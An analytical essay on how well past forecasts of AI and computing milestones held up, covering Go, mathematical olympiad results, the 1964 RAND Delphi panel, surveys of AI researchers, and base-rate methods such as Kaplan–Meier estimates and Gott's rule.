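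Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, came closest to predicting the date. In 2007 he expected success at Go in about ten years, but he favoured chess-style search and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much.

Go programs could still be beaten after AlphaGo's victory. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a top program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Image recognition programs have similar weaknesses and can be fooled with altered pictures.

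### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants discussed their answers in teams and stopped updating them on 31 October (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), a month before ChatGPT came out.

In July 2025, an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

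Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. The model worked in ordinary language within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached only the silver-medal standard, after experts translated the problems into a formal language and the computers worked for two to three days. OpenAI's model also scored 35 in 2025.

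One miss on an event given a 2.3 per cent chance proves little, but the tournament also asked about three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and models did better than expected on all of them. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models helped with every test, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

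The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024.

### FrontierMath and the forecasts of 2025

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

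*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Musk's predictions about self-driving cars have overrun by considerably more.

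The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes solution came less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

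Todd blames part of his error on how he extrapolated early progress. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a few months. After four more periods of the same length, it would reach 12 per cent if it kept gaining two points each time, but 64 per cent if it kept doubling. Early progress on a hard test is often closer to doubling. Todd had also assumed that a speed-up in 2024 would partly fade, and it did not.

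Some people did much better. Epoch AI scored forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. The forecasters were mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
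| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because a new OpenAI model raised the score to 24 per cent around the time of the survey. It was higher, though, than the figure Todd chose months later for a date a year further off. These forecasters expected unusually fast progress, since half of them thought machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those with longer timelines did about as well on the survey as those with shorter timelines.

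### Different limits or a faster pace?

The table gives overrun ratios for four of the forecasts that named a date or a duration. A ratio below 1 means the limit fell earlier than forecast.

| Forecast | Expected time | Actual time | Overrun ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats people at Go | 100 years | 19 years | 0.19 |
| Coulom, 2014: the same, without a handicap | 10 years | 1.8 years | 0.18 |
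| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open problem | About 30 years | 1.8 years | 0.06 |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | 16 months | Under 5 months | Under 0.3 |

These limits may have fallen quickly because the tasks differ in kind from driving or housework. A Go board contains everything relevant to the game. Computers can check who has won, or whether a formal proof is valid, so a program can practise without waiting for people to supply examples. The forecasts also concerned performance in tests, where one match or exam can be enough to settle a forecast, rather than ordinary use. Epoch AI notes that even the research tasks in RE-Bench are "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

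Chess doesn't fit this reading well, because it is as self-contained as Go, yet its limit lasted forty years after Simon's address. Go was on Dreyfus's list in 1965, so its limit lasted at least 51 years. The Go limit fell quickly only if measured from the later forecasts, which people happened to make near the end of that period.

The other explanation is that progress sped up. Recent forecasts were too low for tasks as different as school mathematics, computer security and earning money. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, adds political forecasting. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions and might be the wrong tool for the job. A year later he thought they were close to competing, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting contest. He works with a company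 that makes such systems, but the contest rankings are public. Forecasting is very different from Go because the answers depend on events all over the world and may take months to arrive.

However, Todd's comparison covers only 18 months and relies heavily on tests that AI companies were trying to improve on. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Waymo also failed to fix its cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes in the same months that models were solving the remaining FrontierMath problems. A household robot that arrived well ahead of schedule would be much better evidence of a general speed-up than another mathematics record.

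## How complete lists of past forecasts turned out

People retell the forecasts that experts got badly wrong, so a collection of famous cases makes experts look worse than they are. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts and 40 fail. If people remember half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, they will remember 20 failures and six successes, and conclude that experts are wrong 77 per cent of the time. A list of forecasts written before any of their dates had passed avoids this problem, because its author couldn't choose items by how they turned out. Such lists still have weaknesses, because the author chose the questions, some of the wording may be vague, and someone has to judge the outcomes.

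### RAND's automation panel of 1964

In 1963 and 1964 RAND ran a *Delphi survey* about the next fifty years. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questionnaires separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They can learn from one another without being swayed by a persuasive speaker or a famous name.

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The study had six panels, on subjects from space to the prevention of war. The automation panel was small, with 10 responses in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the last.

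The panel first suggested developments that might happen. For each one, members divided 100 percentage points among future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each member thought the development had an even chance of having happened, and the median of those years became the panel's forecast. In the last two rounds, members who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and everyone could revise their dates.

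One item concerned a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that the machine only had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The middle half of the answers then narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, and the median moved from 1995 to 1990, which was at least thirty years too early.

The final list had 25 developments. The table omits eight that are too unclear to score or don't describe a task that computers did badly, such as education becoming a respectable leisure pastime. It scores the other 17 by their wording. Where the table gives a range, the median lies between those of the neighbouring items, because Gordon and Helmer's chart is in date order. "On time" means the development had happened by the median year.

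| Development | Median forecast | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | Most controlled flights by the mid-1970s, but never all aircraft | Not met |
| Direct links from stores to banks | 1974–78 | Terminals in Nebraska supermarkets, 1974 | On time |
| Widespread use of simple teaching machines | 1974–78 | Classroom computers spread in the 1980s | Late |
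| Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines | 1974–78 | 1990s or later | Late |
| Libraries that find and copy documents automatically | 1974–78 | 1990s | Late |
| Automated searches of legal information | 1974–78 | Lexis, 1973 | On time |
| Translation with correct grammar | 1978 | About 2016 | Late |
| Automated rapid transit | 1978–79 | BART trains near San Francisco, 1972 | On time |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Partly in industry, not in national planning | Not met |
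| Electronic limbs and aids for the blind | 1979–88 | On sale by the early 1980s | On time |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–88 | Successful hospital trial in Leeds, 1972 | On time |
| Widespread robot services, including housework and refuse collection | 1988 | Mostly floor cleaners | Not met |
| Widespread use of computers in tax collection, with access to all business records | 1988–90 | Computers, but not access to all records | Not met |
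| A score above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s | Late |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 2002 | Driverless taxis, but no automated highways | Not met |
| Newspapers printed at home | 2002–10 | Possible with a home printer by 2000 | On time |
| A brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants that restore lost abilities | Not met |

Six of the 17 items were on time. If the median forecasts had been unbiased, about eight or nine would have been. But even if the items were independent, an unbiased panel would get six or fewer on time by chance about one time in six, so the count is only weak evidence of optimism. The count could also easily be five or seven, because the Leeds program diagnosed abdominal pain better than doctors did but few hospitals used anything like it, and aircraft tracking came close to meeting its date.

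The panel was much better at predicting when the first working system would appear than when ordinary people could rely on one. None of the five forecasts that specified "widespread use" came true on time, compared with half of the other 12.

The panel was also far too confident. Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels, including this one, for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident each development would happen. For medians up to 2000, the 90 per cent year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. The panels were therefore 90 per cent confident that the overrun ratio would be no more than 1.8.

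For translation, the panel allowed 14 years, so it should have been 90 per cent confident of success within

14 × 1.8 ≈ 25 years, or by 1989

Machine translation took about 52 years to become reliable enough for everyday reading, a ratio of 3.7. Automatic planning, robot services and the IQ score also clearly passed the 1.8 mark. Four more items passed it if "all aircraft", "all business records" and similar phrases are taken literally. Only one or two of the 14 items with medians up to 2000 should have passed it, but between four and eight did.

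Other people could score the list differently. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that would happen gradually.

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) uses a looser standard. She counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, without considering whether they arrived by 1978. By that standard, 11 of the 17 items in the table came true.

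The final chart also left out personal, pocket-sized high-speed computers, which the panel had considered in the second round. Gordon and Helmer dropped some questions that seemed unimportant and had produced widely differing answers. They couldn't have known which forecasts would come true, so this didn't bias the selection towards failures, but a list fixed in advance can still miss the developments that matter most.

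### The Kahn–Wiener list and two more Delphi surveys

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright, who scored the list in 2002, found that fewer than half of the innovations had happened in time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had.

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did much better than the RAND panel's, but the test was easier. They gave every innovation the same deadline, 33 years away, so one could arrive twenty years later than engineers had hoped and still count. Some of their computing items, such as pocket telephones, also depended more on smaller and cheaper electronics than on a new ability. The cost of electronics was already falling steadily in 1967, and that trend was easier to extrapolate than progress in machine translation.

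Another Delphi survey, from 1969, did badly. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked its contributors to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This evidence is useful because it comes from the forecasters themselves, though disillusioned people may judge their old answers harshly.

Researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute applied the Delphi method to AI products and their effects on society in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). Their survey is closer to the subject of computing limitations than RAND's broad list. To judge how good the experts' dates were, someone has to compare each product with what eventually arrived, and decide whether a prototype counts or only a product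 on sale.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. They repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and about 740 respondents, only 45 of whom had taken part the first time. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the median forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The table shows some of the milestones, with later outcomes added.

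| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | By 2025 for most major languages |
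| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | No clear case yet |

The 2016 forecasts looked accurate in 2023. Alexander found that six had been too early and six too late, and most of the errors were small.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. Nine of the 32 milestones had arrived by 2023, all before their median dates. No milestone could be late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so soon, and about three such surprises would have been normal among 32 milestones. Some of the nine, including the poker result, had happened before the survey. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

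Alexander suspects that many respondents simply chose a delay that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved later by three years, although six years had passed and progress had been fast. The 2016 answers also depended heavily on the question. The median answer was 2061 when respondents were asked about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when they were asked about every *occupation*.

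The researchers made the opposite error with laundry folding. In 2016 they expected it to take about five and a half years, and it has now taken at least ten. The ratio of actual to predicted time is therefore at least 1.8, compared with about 0.2 for theorem proving. Companies film robots folding clothes, but these demonstrations are a long way from matching the best human folders on whatever comes out of the dryer. The researchers had expected theorem proving to take roughly nine times as long as laundry folding.

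The order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached had almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. They expected the first milestone to be in the video game Angry Birds, but people were still beating computers at it in 2023.

The grading is also partly a matter of opinion. Alexander marks transcription of varied accents as achieved in 2022 in his table for the 2016 survey, but as not yet achieved in his table for the second survey.

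### Forecasting test scores a year ahead

Forecasts of test scores avoid most arguments about wording. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for forecasters at the company Hypermind to compete for prize money by predicting what the best published scores on four AI tests would be at the end of June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
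| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (naming actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures that an opponent has altered) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the forecasters started, the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent. They expected it to rise by about 6 points, and it rose by about 43. They underestimated how fast the field was moving, though their error would have been much smaller if the forecast had come due a few days earlier, before Google published the winning result.

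For robust accuracy on adversarial images, the last row, the forecasters expected an improvement of more than four points, but the actual improvement was less than one. The same group, using the same method over the same months, was far too pessimistic about mathematics, so "AI progress" was too broad a category for predicting either result.

A larger tournament showed a similar split. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019 for the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 of them had a clear answer by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reported no overall bias in the forecasts, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

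The errors about computing power may be weak evidence about AI. Some of the questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and several near the top had none of the graphics processors that AI relies on. About 70 per cent of all the forecasts still beat a method that treated every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely, but the forecasters did worse than Metaculus users usually do on numerical questions, despite the prize money.

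### Rodney Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight with 53 dates, and he has scored it every year since. By the summer of 2026, he had settled 34 of the dates, including seven that had not yet passed.

Twenty-four of the 34 predictions are "no earlier than" dates, which come true if nothing happens. For example, Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. He was right, but their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent, and he now thinks his date was probably wildly optimistic. Someone who knew nothing about the technology and wrote "no earlier than 2040" next to every item would also have had a nearly perfect record.

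Brooks settled seven of his dates early. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he counts all six as correct. The seventh was a prediction that companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week *by* 2026. It failed, and he admits he was too optimistic.

He also decides what the terms in his predictions mean. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. By "driverless" he meant that nobody would help the cars, but he has relaxed this to let Waymo's service count. The change is fair and makes it harder for him to be right, but applied consistently, it also makes another of his predictions wrong. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

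Brooks's predictions were still worth making. In 2017 General Motors promised large-scale robotaxi services by 2019, but Brooks predicted that even a restricted service in a major city would not come before 2021. Waymo began offering the public rides without an employee in the car in October 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix rather than in a major city. Brooks was very nearly wrong, so this prediction is a much better test of his judgement than the one about electric cars.

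### Ninety-five forecasts of a single event

Forecasts of human-level AI are a different reference class, or set of past cases to compare a new forecast with. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 of these forecasts, made since 1950. They found that 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

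All 15 forecasts had failed, but because they all concerned the same event, they are not 15 separate pieces of evidence about how often forecasts fail. As long as the event hadn't happened, every forecast that came due had to be wrong. RAND's list could produce both hits and misses because it covered separate developments, so automated legal searches could arrive in 1973 even if automated housework did not.

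## Calculating a base rate for limitations that persist

A base rate for computing limitations could measure how often the predicted deadlines for overcoming them hold, how late the change usually comes, or how likely a limitation that has already lasted fifty years is to end in the next ten. Only lists of forecasts fixed in advance can show how often deadlines hold, and those lists give different results. Six of the 17 RAND forecasts came true by the median date, while about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts came true within the 33 years they allowed. The famous cases allow only rough estimates of how late the change comes and how quickly old limitations end.

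### Eight overrun ratios

The table gives the overrun ratio, the actual time divided by the promised time, for eight limitations. A plus sign marks a censored case, meaning that the limitation persists and its ratio is still growing. For example, the RAND panel predicted household robots within 24 years, and 62 have passed, so the ratio is at least 62 ÷ 24, or about 2.6.

| Limitation and year of claim | Years promised | End, test stage | Ratio | End, ordinary use | Ratio |
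| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, 1954 | 5 | 2025 | 14.2 | 2016 | 12.4 |
| Chess, 1957 | 10 | 1997 | 4.0 | About 2005 | 4.8 |
| Important new theorem, 1957 | 10 | 2026 | 6.9 | Not yet | 6.9+ |
| Household robots, 1964 | 24 | Not yet | 2.6+ | Not yet | 2.6+ |
| Nearly bug-free software, 1972 | 7 | Not yet | 7.7+ | Not yet | 7.7+ |
| Speech, 1995 | 10 | 2016 | 2.1 | About 2017 | 2.2 |
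| Spam, 2004 | 2 | 2015 | 5.8 | 2015 | 5.8 |
| Self-driving cars, 2012 | 5 | 2020 | 1.6 | Not yet | 2.8+ |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. Translation reached ordinary use before the test stage because ordinary use means everyday reading, which is an easier standard than the whole documents used in the test. Spam filters and driverless cars have no published test against people, so their test-stage dates are when Gmail's inboxes were nearly free of spam and when Waymo first offered the public rides without an employee in the car.

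The table omits Minsky's three-to-eight-year forecast, which he denied making, and the forecasts about FORTRAN and passwords, which had no deadlines. It also omits Lenat's forecasts about common sense, because he revised them often. Adding his original ten-year plan would not change either median below.

Small errors in the starting date barely change the ratio. AGIRecord, a catalogue of failed AI forecasts, dates the chess prediction to its printed version in 1958 instead of the address that Simon and Newell prepared for November 1957, which lowers the ratio only from 4.0 to 3.9. The promised time has a much larger effect. Dostert said "five, perhaps three" years, and using three instead of five raises the ratio for translation from 14.2 to 23.7. The ratio therefore measures how wrong the forecaster was rather than how long the limitation lasted. Spam took only about eleven and a half years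 to control, from January 2004 to July 2015, but its ratio is more than twice the ratio so far for household robots, which have already taken 62 years.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Dropping the censored cases and taking the median of the rest can give a badly wrong estimate. Kaplan and Meier give an example in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). A laboratory puts 100 items on test, and 30 survive the first year. It then adds 1,000 new items, of which 250 survive their first year, while 15 of the 30 older items survive a second. If the laboratory ignores the 250 because it doesn't yet have their second-year results, only 15 of the remaining 850 items, or less than 2 per cent, seem to last two years. But 280 of all 1,100 items (0.255) survived a first year, and half of the 30 followed for a second year survived that too. The better estimate of two-year survival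 is 0.255 × 0.5, or nearly 13 per cent.

Assuming that every unfinished case will last until the end of the study is the opposite mistake, and it makes the survival estimate too high. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* recounts that Kaplan and Meier worked on the problem separately as graduate students of John Tukey at Princeton, and merged their manuscripts on an editor's advice.

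Their method uses each case for as long as anyone has observed it. The estimated share of limitations that survive past a ratio *r* is

*S*(*r*) = the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every ratio up to *r* at which a case ended

Here *d* is the number of cases that ended at that ratio, and *n* is the number still under observation just before it. The calculation for the test stage follows.

| Ratio | Case that ended | *n* | 1 − *d*/*n* | Share surviving |
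| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | Self-driving cars | 8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| 2.1 | Speech | 7 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | Chess | 5 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 5.8 | Spam | 4 | 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 6.9 | New theorem | 3 | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| 14.2 | Translation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Household robots leave the calculation at 2.6 times the predicted time, and software leaves at 7.7 times. The share of limitations that persist doesn't fall when they leave, but each later ending lowers it by more because fewer cases remain. The share first drops below half at 5.8 times the predicted time, so that is the median. A typical ten-year promise in this group would have taken 58 years.

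For ordinary use, speech ends at 2.2, chess at 4.8 and spam at 5.8, while household robots and cars drop out between speech and chess. After spam, the share is

7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.525

The theorem and software cases then drop out, leaving only translation, so the median rises to 12.4, more than double the figure for the test stage. This number depends entirely on the translation case. If translation has to be reliable enough for contracts, that limitation hasn't ended either, and the share never falls below 0.525. Kaplan and Meier point out that when the longest case is censored, the curve is undefined beyond it. The eight cases show only that the ordinary-use median is probably higher than 5.8.

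The test-stage median is not precise either. Kaplan and Meier estimate the variance of each share as

*S*² × the sum of *d* ÷ [*n*(*n* − *d*)]

At a ratio of 4, that gives a variance of 0.36 × (1/56 + 1/42 + 1/20) = 0.033 and a standard error of 0.18. The usual 95 per cent interval for the share surviving runs from 0.24 to 0.96. By the same method, the median could be from about 2 to 14. The formula is only approximate for such a small sample.

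Kaplan and Meier also assume that the point at which observation of a case stops is unrelated to how long the case would have lasted. This is doubtful here, because forecasts that allow more time make cases drop out at lower ratios and may also be less wrong. If so, the estimate is somewhat too high.

### How the selection of cases distorts the result

Catalogues of failed predictions are an extreme example of selection. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 forecasts made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. All 44 failed, because only failed forecasts were included. The failure rate for such forecasts depends on how many were made in total, which the catalogue doesn't record. If people made 60 comparable forecasts in those years, 44 failures would be a rate of 73 per cent, but if they made 1,000, the rate would be about 4 per cent.

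The list leaves out successful forecasts even when it includes the same person's failures. David Levy, a chess player who bet against computers, appears for later bets that he lost but not for the original bet that he won. Keenable also reports that only two of the 44 forecasts were too pessimistic, partly because a forecast is counted only after its deadline has passed. AI researchers who expected a famous open problem to last until about 2054 have already been proved wrong, but their forecast is excluded because that date is still 28 years away.

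The catalogue also cannot show how late the failed forecasts were. It includes a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code. The catalogue still counts his forecast as one miss, the same as a forecast that is decades overdue.

OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included the number of problems its model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent. Full solutions made up 63 per cent of the 372, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Without the total, readers could not estimate how likely the model was to solve another problem.

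People remember the eight cases behind the Kaplan–Meier estimate partly because the limitations lasted longer than predicted, which makes the medians too high. Keenable's list has the same fault, but more severely.

Another problem is that some people made several forecasts. Nine people made 23 of the 44 forecasts in Keenable's list, and Musk alone made six. Someone who underestimates a problem once will probably do it again, so six misses by one person are much weaker evidence than six by different people. Repeat forecasts make a list look more precise than it is, and they make forecasters in general look worse if the most confident people also make the most forecasts. The eight cases come from only six sources, because Simon and Gates each supplied two.

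Shifting definitions can raise or lower the calculated base rate. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that automation often changes a task instead of copying it, as when portable music players spread without automating concert halls. Washing machines and dishwashers have taken over a lot of housework in the same way. The RAND panel did quite well on housework if a scorer counts these machines, but badly if the scorer requires a robot. People may also raise the standard once a machine has met it, which makes the limitation seem to last longer.

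Finally, anyone scoring an old forecast already knows what happened and can choose the reading that makes the better story. The Robbins proof of 1996 is a defensible end date for the theorem forecast, and using it lowers the test-stage median from 5.8 to 4.0. Scoring Gates's forecast by his talk of putting spammers out of business raises the median to 6.9. Under the strictest reading of every forecast, chess is the only one of the eight limitations that has ended in ordinary use.

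### Will it last as long again?

A rule that needs no list of past cases comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he assumed that he had arrived at a random point in its life. There was then a 50 per cent chance that he was in the middle half. If a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, three times as much remained, and if three-quarters had passed, a third as much remained. Gott therefore gave it even odds of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, set out the general method. If something has lasted *t* years, the chance that it will last at least *s* more is

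*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A limitation that has lasted fifty years thus has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another fifty, and a 17 per cent chance (10/60) of ending within ten years.

This is the median version of the rule. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) explains that people also use a version in which the *average* remaining life equals the current age, and that the two versions can't both be true. If the average version holds at every age, a limitation has a one-in-four chance of lasting as long again, and the fifty-year-old limitation has a 31 per cent chance of ending within ten years.

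The rule can hold even if a limitation never gets harder to overcome. Suppose it has the same unknown chance of ending every year, and at the start every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After *n* years without an ending, the estimated chance that it ends in the next year is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), a result that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. The estimate falls because each year the limitation survives is further evidence that the yearly chance was low all along.

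The physicist Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule works only when nobody can identify a natural time scale, such as a dog's lifespan. In 1999 he listed six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching it, and Caves offered him odds of two to one. Gott declined, saying he didn't bet, and all six dogs had died by 2008. Computing limitations have no fixed lifespan, so the rule's assumption is more reasonable for them, but applying the rule means ignoring everything else known about the task, such as a test score that rises every year.

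Translation shows the errors this can cause. By the whole-document standard, the limitation lasted from 1954 to 2025. When the ALPAC committee reported in 1966, the limitation was 12 years old, so the rule's median end date was 1978. In 1990, when IBM published its statistical method, the rule gave 2026, only one year late. In 2018, when Microsoft's system matched people on single sentences, the rule gave 2082, which was 57 years late, even though the evidence of progress was stronger than in 1990.

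The rule worked well in 1990 by luck, because that year was about halfway through the limitation's life. Anyone who applied it before the middle of 1989 would have expected the end too soon, and anyone who applied it later would have expected it too late. Ord shows that if someone estimates the remaining life of anything once a year, half of the estimates will come from the first half of its life and be too low, and the others will be too high. The rule is therefore well calibrated even when nearly every estimate is far off.

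### The chance of an ending within ten years

The eight cases allow a broader test of the rule. Based on the test-stage dates, the next table shows how many limitations were still open a given number of years after the claim. It excludes any that are still open but have not yet lasted a full ten years beyond that point.

| Years since the claim | Still open | Ended in the next ten years | Endings expected by Gott's rule |
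| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

The rule predicts about eight endings, but there were only four. Most of the gap comes from the first two rows, where the rule predicts that young limitations will end quickly. Limitations that ended quickly rarely became famous enough to be in the sample, so the table is not strong evidence against the rule.

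Whether a limitation ends seems to depend more on the calendar year than on how long it has lasted. Before 2015, the eight limitations had been open for a combined total of about 283 years after their claims, and only one, chess, had ended. Since then they have been open for another 54 years combined, and five more have ended. A limitation would have a 3.5 per cent chance of ending within ten years at the earlier rate and a 60 per cent chance at the later one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because 2015 looks like a turning point only in hindsight and the same advances in machine learning helped end several of the limitations.

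Kaplan and Meier warned about this kind of change. If surgeons improve an operation five years before someone analyses the records, the survival of earlier patients is a poor guide to that of later ones.

Mathematics offers a larger sample. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, applied the Kaplan–Meier method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, using records last updated in 2020. The curve fitted a constant yearly chance of solution, with half of the conjectures solved after 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about one problem from a list of 100 every 20 months. But djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, about a hundred times that rate. This gap is far too large to be explained by differences between the two lists, or by Bergal's warning that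 people may be more likely to remember some kinds of conjecture than others.

Sempere observes that predicting no change does well "until it doesn't". Someone who predicted each year from 1860 that the Riemann hypothesis would still be open at year's end would have been right 166 times in a row and wrong in 2026.

### The range the data allow

The median ratios need a correction for the missing successes, though it has to be a crude one. Suppose one forecast came true on time for every two famous late cases, roughly the share on RAND's list. Adding four on-time cases to the eight late ones multiplies every surviving share by 8/12. The median ratio then falls from 5.8 to 2.1 for the test stage and from 12.4 to 4.8 for ordinary use. The correction is probably too large for ordinary use, since none of RAND's five forecasts of "widespread use" came true on time.

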